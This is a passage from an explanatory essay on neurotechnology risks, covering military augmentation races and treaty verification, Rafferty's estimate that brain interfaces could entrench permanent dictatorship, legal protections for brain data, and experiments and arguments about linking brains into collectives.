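Competition over standards may also matter. *Who will lead the Brain-Computer Interface race?* (The News International, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry announced a new working group on brain-interface standards in November 2026. In *Neurotechnology and international security*, Kosal and Putney (2023) predict that China will adopt the technology earlier than the United States, although it started later and with less funding. They warn that a late adopter could lose the chance to set ethical and legal norms, especially for war. If they are right, even a country that mainly wants to limit the technology has a reason to adopt it early.

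Evidence of attempts to augment healthy people is much thinner. Matthews and colleagues cite 2019 research on Chinese military institutions that had invested in brain interfaces, enhanced human performance and genetic engineering. In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted trade with several organisations in China that it accused of supporting the Chinese military. It said this support included "purported brain-control weaponry", but a weapon meant to disrupt an enemy's brain would not augment anyone.

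The best-known American experiment didn't involve a healthy soldier either. In 2015 a paralysed woman used her brain signals to fly a simulated F-35 fighter in a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (Breaking Defense, 2020). Research on training comes closer to augmentation. Mantellassi and Madziwa cite articles from 2017 and 2018 about plans by DARPA and US Army researchers to use stimulation to help soldiers learn faster or perform better. But they say military work in general is at a very early stage, with much of the research still in laboratories in a few countries. None of these accounts describes a healthy soldier with a brain implant, though a secret programme would not appear in them.

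### Why they might race on AI instead

At the pace of China's first commercial NEO operations, about 35 a year, surgeons would need about 14 years to implant the device in a battalion of 500 soldiers. A government could train more surgeons to speed this up, but it would be giving healthy soldiers a device whose known benefits are for people with paralysis. Even for simpler equipment such as exoskeletons, or wearable mechanical frames, Wavell Room's *Military Human Augmentation* (2025) finds the evidence of usefulness to soldiers unconvincing so far and identifies powering them as a basic difficulty.

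An army can copy AI software to every unit in a day and replace it when a better version appears. AI also competes directly with the most likely military use of brain interfaces, which is piloting drones. If software flies the drone, the pilot's steering speed matters much less. A brain interface replaces the joystick but not the radio link, so an enemy who jams the radio also defeats a pilot with an implant.

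Augmentation would be more valuable to an army that had to keep people in charge, perhaps because a law required a human to approve every strike. A faster or wiser human would then give it an advantage that AI alone couldn't. In 2021 the British and German planners gave a broader reason to keep people involved, that humans were still unrivalled "for now" in general intelligence, but that reason has since weakened.

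Augmentation could make an AI race worse. Benson-Tilsen suggests in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that a government might pursue AGI more urgently if a rival were making its people more intelligent and not sharing the method. If one country secretly began a reprogenetics programme and another found out ten years later, the second could not catch up quickly. Its own enhanced children would take years to grow up, but it could spend more on AI immediately. Benson-Tilsen thinks AI researchers might also hurry, out of fear that enhanced people would replace them or stop their work.

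He doesn't estimate how likely this is. The extra pressure may be small, because governments already have strong military and economic reasons to want better AI. It would matter most during a halt to AI development, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to use to raise human intelligence. A country that saw its rival producing a generation of geniuses would have a new reason to break the agreement. If its AI effort succeeded, it might dominate the rival long before the children grew up, but if it lost control of the AI, neither country would win.

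The obvious way to prevent a race is to share the method, so that nobody expects a rival to pull ahead. Governments could require sharing in the agreement that halts AI. They would have to agree on this early, because Benson-Tilsen also warns that countries quarrelling over HIA may find it harder to cooperate on AI.

### Could rivals agree to hold back?

In the first table, each side gains exactly one point by augmenting, whatever the other side does. So an agreement not to augment works if breaking it brings an average penalty of more than one point. If inspectors caught every violation, a penalty of just over one point would be enough. If they caught only one in four, the penalty would have to exceed four points, the value of the best outcome in the table.

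Whether cheating benefits a side also depends on how quickly its rival finds out. Suppose the two sides face the same choice every year and value each year's points at 90 percent of the previous year's. If both hold back forever, each gets 3 points a year, for a total value of 30. A side that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival finds out, and then 2 a year once both are augmenting. Cheating is worth 29.4 in total if it stays secret for six years and 30.4 if it stays secret for seven. On these numbers, inspectors have about six years to discover a violation before cheating becomes the better choice. They would have less time if the cheater could turn a short lead into permanent control.

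Inspectors couldn't check for augmentation just by counting devices. The British and German planners note that the same brain interface could help a stroke patient recover, help a novice learn a task or make a specialist even better, so inspectors would need to know who was using it. An implant shows up on a head scan, but few armies would let a rival scan their pilots, and soldiers could take off a headset before inspectors arrived. Embryo selection would be harder still to detect in a person, because a selected child's gene variants could have come together by chance, so inspectors would have to watch the clinics.

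International bodies have hardly begun to address this. Mantellassi and Madziwa report that UN discussions of brain technology have mostly concerned human rights and ethics. They found little discussion of it in disarmament forums, though it came up briefly in a Security Council briefing that Switzerland organised in 2024. The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons would cover a toxic agent that attacks the brain, but probably not a headset that keeps a country's own soldiers alert.

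The United States and the European Union have taken early steps towards export controls on brain technology. Such controls could slow a rival down, but they could also encourage it to build its own industry, which China is already trying to do. They might also keep useful devices from patients.

Sharing takes the opposite approach by giving both sides each advance at the same time, so neither can end up with 4 against the other's 1. Both would then augment, so sharing works well if augmenting together is worth 4 to each side and badly if it is worth only 2. Two governments might share a treatment that improves memory, but probably not a system that helps soldiers aim.

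The receiving country would also have to trust what it was given. Kosal and Putney note that people who use brain technology from abroad may put their private data at risk. A government would have more reason to accept a published design that its own engineers could check and build. Genetic methods might be easier to share than implants in this respect, since no foreign company would control the result afterwards.

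A narrower agreement may be more realistic than a ban on all augmentation. Governments could promise not to put implants in healthy soldiers and not to punish anyone who refuses a device, while leaving medical use alone. Even this would be hard to verify. But no country is known to have an implant that makes healthy soldiers better at their jobs, so governments would give up very little by making the promise now.

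## Could brain interfaces make a dictatorship harder to end?

A government could keep a promise not to augment its soldiers and still use brain interfaces against its own citizens. Jack Rafferty argues in the forum post *A new x-risk factor* (2020) that this could produce a dictatorship that never ends. That would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity would permanently lose its prospects. Rafferty (2021) repeats the argument in a journal paper but leaves out the forum post's probabilities.

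### Why Rafferty thinks it could last forever

Dictators usually lose power when citizens revolt, insiders turn against them or foreign enemies defeat them. They can deter foreign enemies with nuclear weapons, and Rafferty thinks brain interfaces would protect them from citizens and insiders.

At present, a careful official who despises the ruler can hide it. An interface that matched emotions to thoughts would expose the official before they told anyone. If it could also stimulate the brain, the state could punish a disloyal thought with pain or fear as it occurred, or prevent people from feeling anger at the government. Police could put an interface in a captured rebel, who would then willingly lead them to the others. With no dissidents left to suppress, the regime would also avoid the outrage that follows a violent crackdown.

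The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian state, one that tries to control private life and belief as well as politics, would be stable only if it ruled the world, because otherwise its people could see that others lived better. Rafferty replies that people whose loyalty came from a device wouldn't be tempted by life elsewhere, so a single country could stay totalitarian indefinitely. Ordinary dictators would then have a strong reason to become totalitarian, because it would help them survive.

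Dictatorship could spread to every country without any conquest. Countries sometimes change from democracy to dictatorship, and sometimes back. Rafferty describes a world where the change back never happens, so that "democracies are mortal but dictatorships live forever". If brain interfaces had that effect, free countries would fall one at a time and none would recover.

It matters a lot whether a dictatorship could last forever or just for a very long time. Suppose, for illustration, that each free country has a 0.5 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship every year. If no dictatorship ever ends, 61 percent of the countries that were free at the start are still free after a century, and 8 percent after five centuries. But if each dictatorship has even a 0.1 percent chance of ending every year, the free share eventually settles at about a sixth instead of falling to zero. The average dictatorship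 would last a thousand years, which would be horrible, but humanity could still recover.

One commenter on the 2020 post asked what would keep a regime's goals fixed for that long, since dictators die and their successors may want something else. Rafferty suggests that a dictator might give the heirs implants too and slightly reprogram them. That would make betrayal less likely, but somebody would still have to run and repair the system for thousands of years without changing its purpose.

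Carl Shulman, who also commented on the post, objected that free countries could use the same technology to stay free. For example, security forces could swear to uphold the constitution and use inspected interfaces to show that they meant it. He also expected AGI to arrive long before this process had gone on for centuries.

### How the estimate works

Rafferty estimates the chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship of this kind within 100 years by multiplying five probabilities. Each is the chance of one step if the earlier steps have happened.

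| Step | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable interfaces appear and become popular | 70% | 85% |
| Some governments use them to control their people | 30% | 70% |
| This kind of rule spreads across the world | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches practically everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts indefinitely | 90% | 95% |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

A government meets the second condition if it controls roughly a fifth of its population in this way. Rafferty rounds the lower result up to 1 percent and calls it conservative. Before rounding, it is nearly ten times Toby Ord's estimate of 0.1 percent for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the same period.

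Rafferty also compares the 0.85 percent with Caplan's estimate of a 5 percent chance of lasting global totalitarianism in the next thousand years, or about 0.5 percent a century, and concludes that interfaces would almost double the risk. That doesn't follow, because the 0.85 percent includes futures in which a dictatorship uses interfaces but would have lasted without them. To find the added risk, Rafferty would have to estimate the chance of permanent dictatorship with and without interfaces.

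The estimate is the product of its inputs, so cutting any one of them to a tenth cuts the result to a tenth. Each of these variations starts from the lower estimate and changes one number.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85% |
| Suitable interfaces: 10% instead of 70% | 0.12% |
| Government use: 70% instead of 30% | 2.0% |
| Global spread: 20% instead of 5% | 3.4% |
| Lasting indefinitely: 10% instead of 90% | 0.09% |

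Shulman thought Rafferty's 70 percent estimate was too high. Rafferty had given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and reasoned that mind-reading interfaces would be easier to build. Shulman expected AGI first, because experiments on living brains are so difficult. AI has since advanced much faster than implants, which supports his view, although better AI could also speed up neuroscience.

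But he thought the 5 percent estimate for global spread was too low. A large totalitarian state wouldn't have to conquer its rivals if it could outgrow them, perhaps by getting ahead in AI or space. Another commenter doubted that the regime would have a 90 percent chance of lasting, since a nuclear war or a famine might destroy the industry it relied on.

Rafferty is highly confident only that the estimates are right to within a factor of 100. For the lower one, that allows anything from about 0.01 percent to 85 percent.

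### Reading someone who doesn't want to be read

The best decoders are trained on people who cooperate. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes Brain2Qwerty v2, which turns brain activity into sentences in real time without surgery and approaches the accuracy of some implants. *Text Without Typing* reports that nine people typed sentences for a total of 90 hours to train it, inside a machine that measures the brain's magnetic activity. A prisoner could refuse to type the training sentences. Even after a decoder had been trained on their brain, a prisoner could try thinking about something else, which was enough to disrupt the fMRI decoder.

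A decoder trained on volunteers might not work on anyone else. Shulman, like Bostrom, expected each brain to represent complex thoughts in its own way, although the early stages of vision are organised similarly in different people. A political opinion may therefore look different in every brain. Conduit's data could help to test this, because the company has recorded thousands of people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*. A decoder that worked on a stranger straight away would be much more useful to a secret police force than one that needed hours of training on each suspect.

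The police might not need to decode whole sentences, though. Rafferty cites a 2018 study in which a consumer headset picked up signs that people recognised faces they couldn't consciously remember seeing. An interrogator could show a prisoner photographs of suspected rebels and look for the same response. But recognising a rebel doesn't make someone an accomplice, and a strong reaction to a picture of the ruler could reflect either fear or hatred.

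### Can stimulation make someone loyal?

Rafferty's evidence that stimulation could reinforce obedience or create aversion includes two experiments on mice, from 2009 and 2012. The researchers had genetically altered the animals' neurons to respond to light, which gave them far more precise control than they would get with an electrode in a human brain.

Results in people are more modest. Deep brain stimulation can change someone's mood, and Yaeger (2026) notes in a law article that researchers have used stimulation without surgery to modify fear memories and influence decisions. A state might use such methods to make a person calmer or less cautious. To make them loyal to a particular ruler, it would have to attach a lasting feeling to one idea, and nobody has shown that stimulation can do this.

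Causing pain is easier, but prisons can already do that. A brain interface would add the power to punish thoughts, which depends on reading them correctly. If the decoder made many mistakes, people would suffer at random and couldn't learn which thoughts to avoid. If it was fairly accurate, they might learn to think about resistance in ways it didn't recognise, as one commenter suggested. The controllers could retrain it, but it would sometimes lag behind these new ways of thinking.

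A regime that only wanted people to be passive could dull everyone's anger all the time without decoding their brain signals. This would probably make them work less well too. Sedative drugs could do much the same without brain surgery.

### Monitoring the generals instead of the public

The most practical objection on the forum was that Rafferty's scenario requires a cheap consumer device that both reads and stimulates the brain accurately. The commenter thought this would probably have to be an implant, which regulators could restrict to medical use, and that military versions would cost too much for a whole population. Today's two-way devices are consistent with this view. They are mostly clinical, and *Superintelligence, Superintimate* argues for such systems only under medical supervision.

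The numbers also support the commenter's view. Implanting a fifth of the population in a country of 50 million, or ten million people, would take a thousand surgical teams ten years if each team did four operations a day, 250 days a year. Patients would need follow-up care, and many people would resist or flee.

Rafferty mainly answers that the state might not have to force anyone to get an implant. People would get them to treat disease or to compete at work, every improvement would seem justified, and a government could later take over the devices already in their heads. Rafferty also expects the devices' cost and size to stop being barriers soon, because so many companies and governments are working on both. Regulation might not prevent a takeover, because countries often abandon protections in a crisis. Before the Second World War, for example, many people considered the deliberate bombing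 of civilians unthinkable, but both sides did it during the war.

The commenter proposed improving non-surgical, read-only devices until few people would want an implant. According to the 2021 paper, this could backfire by showing people what is possible and increasing demand for implants.

Decker's argument in *No We Should Not Develop Telepathy* does not depend on mass use. Decker argues that a regime can already suppress unarmed crowds as long as its security forces are willing to shoot, so it only has to monitor the people who could seize power or refuse to shoot. Romania, which Rafferty gives as an example of a popular uprising, may support this view. A commenter on the 2020 post argued that it was the security services that brought down Nicolae Ceaușescu during the 1989 protests. The commenter also knew of no successful revolt against a dictatorship without some defections from the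 elite.

If the state had to monitor only 10,000 officers and officials, ten surgical teams could give them all brain implants within a year. Headsets would be quicker. *Don't Build Mindreading* describes a scenario in which generals put on a headband at the start of the working day and take a short loyalty quiz, as routine as any other workplace training. Generals who showed too little affection for the leader would be sent for re-education, and any who showed too much for a rival could be fired or worse.

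A brain interface that detected lies would also put an end to secret acts of mercy. Oskar Schindler saved more than a thousand Jews from the Nazis by lying to officials and bribing them. Neither he nor the officials who took his money could have continued if such a device had monitored them.

Even this smaller scheme needs an accurate device. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 are plotting, and the test correctly identifies 90 percent of plotters and 90 percent of loyal officials. It catches 90 plotters but also accuses 990 loyal officials, eleven for every plotter it catches. A dictator might not care about the injustice, but removing a tenth of the leadership could weaken the regime and give frightened officials a reason to rebel. Testing the accused again would help only if the errors were unrelated, and a loyal but nervous general might fail every time.

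The headbands might also fail to predict what matters most, whether soldiers will fire on a crowd. Some who refuse probably don't know they will until somebody gives the order. The technicians who run the headbands could also protect friends and frame enemies, so the ruler would have to worry about them as well as the generals. And officers who heard that the headbands were coming would have a reason to act against the ruler before they arrived.

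### What this would add to AI surveillance

A government can use AI to read a whole population's messages, follow people on cameras and work out who their friends are, without brain data or anyone's cooperation. One reader of *Don't Build Mindreading* therefore wasn't worried that mindreading would help dictators. The reader argued that revolts mostly fail because people can't communicate and coordinate, and that modern governments can stop them from doing either without reading minds.

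The essay stresses how quickly a revolt can grow. A regime can deal with only so many rebels at once, and people join when they learn that others agree with them. Brain interfaces could expose doubters before they said anything. For mass protest, this would probably add little to AI surveillance, since protesters have to talk to one another at some point. It could matter much more for a bodyguard planning to act alone.

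If AI replaced soldiers and officials, as in the coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe, a dictator would have fewer people to test for loyalty. Interfaces would therefore help a dictator most if they became accurate while the regime still relied on humans, and that period looks short because AI is progressing faster than interfaces. But AI would also make constant brain monitoring more practical, because the monitoring would produce far more data than human analysts could go through.

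### Laws that protect brain data

In 2021 Chile went further than most countries by amending its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had used one of its headsets. The case is encouraging, but the court had authority over the company, whereas a dictator could ignore the court or replace its judges.

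UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. A draft quoted by The Sociable would have ruled out using the technology for manipulation "whether through force, coercion, or other means". The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) lists surveillance, coercion and security use among the dangers. But the recommendation is not binding, and countries can choose to use it in writing their own policies (UN News, *Mind over machine*, 2025). It could help governments that want good rules, and critics could cite it when a government doesn't.

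American protections are patchier. Colorado and California passed laws covering brain data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, with Connecticut's taking effect in July 2026. According to MedCity News' *The Ethical Frontiers of Brain-Computer Interfaces*, California's law adds brain data to the "sensitive personal information" covered by the state's consumer privacy act. These laws mostly restrict companies rather than police or armies.

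Three Democratic US senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. It would have the Federal Trade Commission study how to protect brain data, but would not itself set new limits on collecting it. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

A reader of Decker's essay thought the US Constitution already gives strong protection, because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and the Fifth forbids forcing people to incriminate themselves. That may be right, but CAFE notes that courts have not yet addressed searches that involve reading brain signals.

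None of this would stop an established dictatorship, but privacy laws could make one harder to establish, because a new regime can seize whatever companies have stored. Rafferty points out that governments, including democratic ones, often demand data from technology companies. They can't obtain recordings that a company never made or has already deleted.

Export controls look less promising. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling enriched uranium, but brain interfaces need no comparably rare material, and anyone who buys a consumer device can take it apart. Rafferty also considers disabling a regime's implants with cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulses, which are bursts of energy that destroy electronics. A pulse would hit hospitals too, and nobody knows what would happen to people whose implants suddenly failed after years of constant stimulation.

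### Building the safer kinds first

Reliable mind reading would also have good uses. Shulman thought it could make agreements on weapons or AI much easier to enforce, because national leaders could prove they had no secret programme. Voters might use it to check whether candidates meant what they said. But a leader could refuse on grounds of national security or wear a rigged device, while a prisoner could not. *Don't Build Mindreading* concludes that the technology mainly helps "those who rule without consent", and asks people not to build or fund it.

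Differential neurotechnology development, proposed in 2022, is a less drastic alternative. It means building the most beneficial or risk-reducing devices before the others. Its supporters estimated that the world spent about $4 billion a year developing neurotechnology other than drugs, almost none of it directed at this goal. They suggested starting by forecasting which devices would help or harm and setting up a pool of shared patents, two projects that would each cost less than $100,000. Funding companies or research groups to build the devices could cost up to millions of dollars a year per project.

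They thought devices then in human trials could have large effects in 10 to 50 years, with an average guess of 30. Funders may therefore still have time to influence what gets built, but judging which devices are safe is harder. Read-only devices rule out direct control of the brain, which makes them attractive to people worried about a hostile AI. But a good read-only headband would also be close to ideal for a dictator who wants to test the loyalty of generals.

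A device that picked up only what its user was trying to say would be less useful to a dictator. Speech implants in the motor cortex come fairly close to this, although researchers have decoded some inner speech from the same region. Rafferty accepts that companies could limit their devices to speech areas, but doubts they would do so for long, because reading more of the brain would make the devices more useful.

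## Would people with linked brains form a dangerous collective?

A speech implant sends its user's words to a screen or loudspeaker, but a computer could also send them into another person's brain. A brain-to-brain interface does this by reading signals from one brain and stimulating another. Some writers expect such devices to produce linked collectives, groups of people whose brains are connected closely enough that they think or act partly as one agent.

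Researchers disagree about whether anyone should want to link human brains into a collective. Members might lose the ability to disagree or to leave, and a group that worked well might overpower everyone outside it. But people who could share what they know and feel might also cooperate much better than people do now. Experiments so far are a long way from producing either outcome.

### Rats, monkeys and a game like Tetris

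Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory at Duke University linked pairs of rats in 2013. *A brain-to-brain interface for real-time sharing of sensorimotor information* (2013) describes an "encoder" rat that chose between two options while electrodes recorded from its cortex. A computer turned the recording into pulses of current in the matching part of a "decoder" rat's brain. In one task, summarised in *When “I” becomes “We”*, a light showed the encoder which of two levers would bring a reward. The decoder, which had no light, did no better than chance without the link but significantly better with it. The researchers also linked a rat in North Carolina to one in Brazil, and according to Duke Health's *Brain-to-brain interface allows transmission of tactile and motor information between rats*, they hoped to connect many brains into an "organic computer".

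Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues tried this two years later with groups of three or four rats, in *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* (2015). In one test, all the rats in a group received one of two patterns of pulses, and a computer used their combined brain activity to identify the pattern. It was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent when it used a single rat's activity. In another test, three rats passed a signal along a chain and back to the first rat. All four steps had to succeed, so guessing would have worked about 6 percent of the time. The chain worked 35 percent of the time, which is what four steps with 77 percent accuracy each would produce.

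The rats also "forecast" rain with 41 percent accuracy, against 17 percent in sessions without stimulation, but the computer did the forecasting. One rat received a pattern that stood for rising or falling temperature, and two others received one for air pressure. The computer then applied a rule the researchers had chosen, that rain becomes more likely when temperature rises and pressure falls, and sent the answer to all three rats as another pattern. The rats only had to respond differently to two patterns.

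In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015) had three monkeys in separate rooms move a virtual arm with their brain activity. Each monkey controlled two of the three dimensions, and a computer combined their signals. Their success rate rose from 20 percent in the first session to 78 percent in the eleventh. But the computer sent nothing into any monkey's brain, and each animal just watched its own screen.

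In the best-known human experiment, *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018), 15 volunteers in groups of three played a simple game like Tetris. Two "senders" could see whether a falling block needed rotating to fill a gap. Each sender answered by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates, which produced a matching rhythm in their brain waves. The "receiver", in another room, could not see the gap. A magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head gave one pulse for each sender. A strong pulse made the receiver see a flash, which meant "rotate", and a weak one did not. The senders then saw what the receiver had chosen and could send a correction.

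The groups got 81 percent of the blocks right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each group, the software made one sender's answers wrong in 10 of the 16 trials, and receivers gradually learned to rely on the other sender. Jiang and colleagues measured how much a sender's choices revealed about the receiver's, with perfect communication being one bit per decision. The reliable senders averaged 0.34 bits and the unreliable ones 0.05.

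Safety rules kept the pulses eight seconds apart, so even a perfect link could have carried at most an eighth of a bit per second. An advanced typist is about 80 times faster. The receiver didn't experience anyone's thoughts. They saw a flash, which meant "rotate" only because the researchers had explained the code, so a button wired to a lamp could have sent the same message.

Later researchers have tried new kinds of link, but these don't seem to carry much more information. *Human Mind Control of Rat Cyborg's Continuous Locomotion with Wireless Brain-to-Brain Interface* describes a person steering a rat that had electrodes in its brain. *A Brain to Spine Interface for Transferring Artificial Sensory Information* reports sending signals from one rat's brain to another's spinal cord, and *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* describes a link from a guinea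 pig to a person. The 2021 review *Direct Communication Between Brains* found that the applications it covered sent only binary information. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) still uses a system like BrainNet as its example, and suggests that faster wireless networks could make an "Internet of Brains" practical. But BrainNet was slow because of the equipment at each person's head, which a faster network wouldn't fix.

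### How many connections would it take?

The two halves of a human brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. Based on this, Sotala and Valpola (2012) estimate in *Coalescing Minds* that joining two people's minds would take a similar number of connections, or at least millions.

Arbaugh's Neuralink implant has 1,024 electrodes, and the one in a trial published in 2006 had 96. If the number kept doubling at that pace, about every five years, an implant would have a million electrodes in the late 2070s and 200 million in the 2110s. Two devices are weak evidence for a trend, and a new method such as Merge Labs' ultrasound might do far better. But a link between minds also has to write to the brain, which is harder than reading from it.

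The number of fibres may not be a strict requirement. Zohny and Savulescu point out in *When Two Become One* that people born without a corpus callosum have relatively few problems, because their brains use other routes. They also describe Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains connect at the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Each twin can report what the other's eyes see and can move some of the other's limbs. Even with this link, Krista dislikes some foods that Tatiana eats. Two adults whose brains had developed separately would probably find it much harder to share as much as the twins do.

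### Sotala and Valpola's artificial cortex

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy, and the brain's two halves can then seem to have separate knowledge and wishes. When researchers asked each half of one boy's brain about his future, the right half chose racing driver and the left chose draughtsman. Sotala and Valpola reason that joining two brains would, conversely, probably produce one mind with both people's memories and a single stream of attention.

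Merging brains into a single stream of attention would not be worthwhile for most kinds of work, because the group could think about only one problem at a time, whereas ten separate colleagues can think about ten. If two merged people were later disconnected, each would lose access to the other's knowledge unless it had transferred to their own brain during the merger.

Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer to connect people through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex. They think attention results from a kind of competition in the cortex. Each area has several possible interpretations of its input, and other areas strengthen the one that fits their own activity. The interpretation with the most support wins, so at any moment most areas deal with the same object or event. An exocortex that followed the same rules could join the competition and become part of the person's mind.

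The brain and the device would first have to learn to interpret each other's signals, probably over months or years. Memories might gradually spread into the device, and two people could then connect their devices. The living brain can't keep several streams of conscious thought apart because their patterns of activity interfere, but engineers might design the devices to do so. The joined mind would then have one store of memories and several streams of attention. An economist linked to a physicist might notice that an idea from physics solved an economic problem, even though neither would have known to ask the other about it.

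The plan relies on three assumptions about the brain:

1. Most of the cortex processes information by variations of one basic method, so engineers wouldn't have to copy hundreds of different ones.
2. Neuroscientists understand attention well enough to build a device that can take part in it.
3. The cortex naturally moves information from one area to another, so it would also move memories into the device.

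Some striking evidence supports the first assumption. When researchers rerouted signals from young animals' eyes to the area that normally handles sound, that area developed visual responses. But Sotala and Valpola acknowledged a long debate, still unresolved, about how much cortical areas differ. The second assumption still looks optimistic, because neuroscientists disagree about how the brain produces attention and consciousness. The third is true of memories inside a living brain, which often begin in the hippocampus and later depend on the cortex, but nobody has shown that a person's memories would move into a machine. Until someone builds even a small exocortex that a brain accepts as part of itself, all three assumptions remain guesses about how such a device would behave.

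### Would minds that merge outcompete the rest?

Sotala and Valpola argue that minds willing to merge might do better than minds that refuse. Merged minds could use each other's knowledge without spending years learning it. They could also trust each other, because none could hide a plan to break a deal. Sotala and Valpola compare merged minds to bacteria, which survive by taking useful genes from one another and have no separate genetic identity to protect.

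Much of the argument is about uploads, human minds that run as software. An upload that earned enough could pay for the computing power to run more copies of itself. Suppose one contract lawyer is 0.1% better than the next best and doesn't mind being copied. Every employer might then hire copies of that lawyer. If a willingness to merge gave uploads a similar advantage, minds with that trait could quickly outnumber the others.

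| Step in the argument | Would living brains be enough? |
|---|---|
| Merged minds share knowledge and can trust each other | In principle, with far better links than today's |
| They earn more than separate minds | Perhaps, if the gain repays months or years of adjustment |
| They use the money to copy themselves | No, only uploads could do this |
| The copies are just as willing to merge | No, children often reject their parents' values |
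| Most minds stop caring about a separate identity | Only by persuasion, imitation or pressure, which would be much slower |

Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that, among living people, success at work has little to do with how many children someone has. A company of linked people could still grow by recruiting, but people could refuse to join.

Carl Shulman's 2010 paper on the evolution of "superorganisms" depends even more on uploads. A superorganism is a group of copied minds whose members put the group ahead of their own survival. As Sotala and Valpola describe his argument, an upload might see the deletion of one copy as no worse than a brief loss of memory. Researchers could copy such a mind, alter the copies, delete the failures and give more computing power to the successes. Minds that agreed to this could improve much faster than minds that refused. Shulman also asked whether a state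 that could copy minds would be more willing to use weapons of mass destruction, presumably because its people could survive as backups.

Nobody could run this process on people with brain implants, because they can't be copied or restored after a failed experiment. Since AI systems can be copied and restored, Shulman's argument is a better reason to worry about groups of AIs than about groups of linked humans.

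### Dangers that don't need uploads

A linked group of living people could still go wrong, and dissent might be the first thing it loses. Dingemanse (2017), in *Brain-to-brain interfaces and the role of language in distributing agency*, argues that language protects people because it is selective, so they can decide which thoughts to share, and negotiable, so they can check what someone meant and then agree or refuse. Without these protections, he warns, people could end up like amoebas in a slime mould, single cells that gather and move as one body.

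A committee member can keep a vague doubt private until she has worked out whether it is justified. In a linked group, the others might sense the doubt at once and reassure her before she had thought it through. A link that sent only what she chose to send would avoid this, and Dingemanse thinks brain-to-brain interfaces with such checks could be useful. But such a link would also lack much of what merging is supposed to offer beyond ordinary conversation.

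One member might also dominate the others. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a woman whose partner secretly stimulates her brain whenever she begins to question their relationship. She thinks her feelings have changed by themselves. Zohny and Savulescu add that the software could record every signal, which might make the manipulation easier to prove than other forms of psychological control. The record would help only if the partner couldn't alter it.

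A group can also make shared mistakes even if nobody suppresses disagreement. Suppose 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 60 percent of the time. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60 percent of the time if the link makes them all give the same answer. Sharing evidence could improve everyone's judgement, but a group that thinks alike would lose much of the benefit of having 101 people. In the rat experiments, combining brains helped partly because the rats didn't all fail on the same trials.

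BrainNet's receivers could learn to distrust a bad sender because the screen showed them whose signal each pulse carried. A shared memory might have no such label, so if one member of a group sincerely believed something false, the others might remember it too, without knowing where it came from.

People would also face pressure to join. Rivals could force each other into linking, as they could with other kinds of augmentation, but a link also becomes more useful as more people use it. Ten members can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Someone who refused when the group was small would lose little, but as it grew, colleagues might stop explaining things in words. Sotala and Valpola ask whether governments should restrict merging if it gave people a large enough advantage at work. They doubt that a ban would do much if the benefits were great and policing was difficult.

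People who joined freely might later be unable to leave. Sotala and Valpola don't know whether, after a certain point, two minds could separate without serious damage. Even if separation were safe, someone who had stored years of memories in a shared device could lose them. The group might also refuse to let someone who knew its secrets leave.

A person could try to protect themselves with an advance directive, a document that says what should happen to them if they can no longer make decisions. It might say, "Disconnect me if I stop caring about my children." Zohny and Savulescu show that this may not be enough, because after the merger the person may still be able to make decisions and no longer want to disconnect. Doctors would then have to overrule either the person's earlier instructions or their current wishes.

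The worst danger to people outside a linked group is that the group could overpower them. Conspiracies often fail because someone leaks the plan or loses their nerve. Members who could sense each other's doubts would find it much easier to stop a defector, so even a small linked group might be dangerous if it already controlled an army or a powerful AI. People whose brains were augmented but not linked might share a loyalty or a blind spot, but they could still keep secrets from each other.

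A dangerous collective of linked brains is far-fetched for now. People plotting over BrainNet could exchange only a few words an hour, so they would coordinate better by meeting in person.

### Who would be responsible for what the group did?

Outsiders would need some way to hold a linked group to account. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Minds*, argue that the usual theories of shared action don't fit such groups. Shared action, in those theories, generally requires people to know they are part of a group and intend to act as one. The three monkeys didn't know about each other, yet they seemed to move the arm together. People in a linked group might likewise contribute to a decision without feeling that they had made it, or even knowing that anyone had.

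Lyreskog and colleagues sort the technologies by how directly they act on the brain and how many ways information flows. The details matter for responsibility:

| Type | What it connects | Difficulty in assigning responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| DigiMind | People using ordinary tools such as a group chat | Little that is new, since members know they are working together |
| NetMind | Large groups whose answers an algorithm combines | No member may understand how the group reached its decision |
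| UniMind | A few brains, with signals going mostly one way | The joined agent may no longer exist after they disconnect |
| MacroMind | Many brains and a computer, with signals going in all directions | Nobody may be able to tell where an idea began |

If two people merged, committed a fraud and then disconnected, a court could blame each of them separately, blame both as a group, or decide that the guilty mind no longer exists. The last option would encourage crime. Lyreskog and colleagues suggest that if a group can be separated, its members might be responsible for whatever they intended or could foresee. If it can't, there may be no choice but to treat it as one individual.

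The foresight rule is sensible, but it could reward people for knowing as little as possible. A firm might design its network so that no employee could predict what the whole network would do. Legislators could address this by holding people responsible for joining or running a group that kept no usable record of its decisions. It would still be unclear how to punish a permanently merged group in which some of the original people had objected.

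### The case for a hivemind

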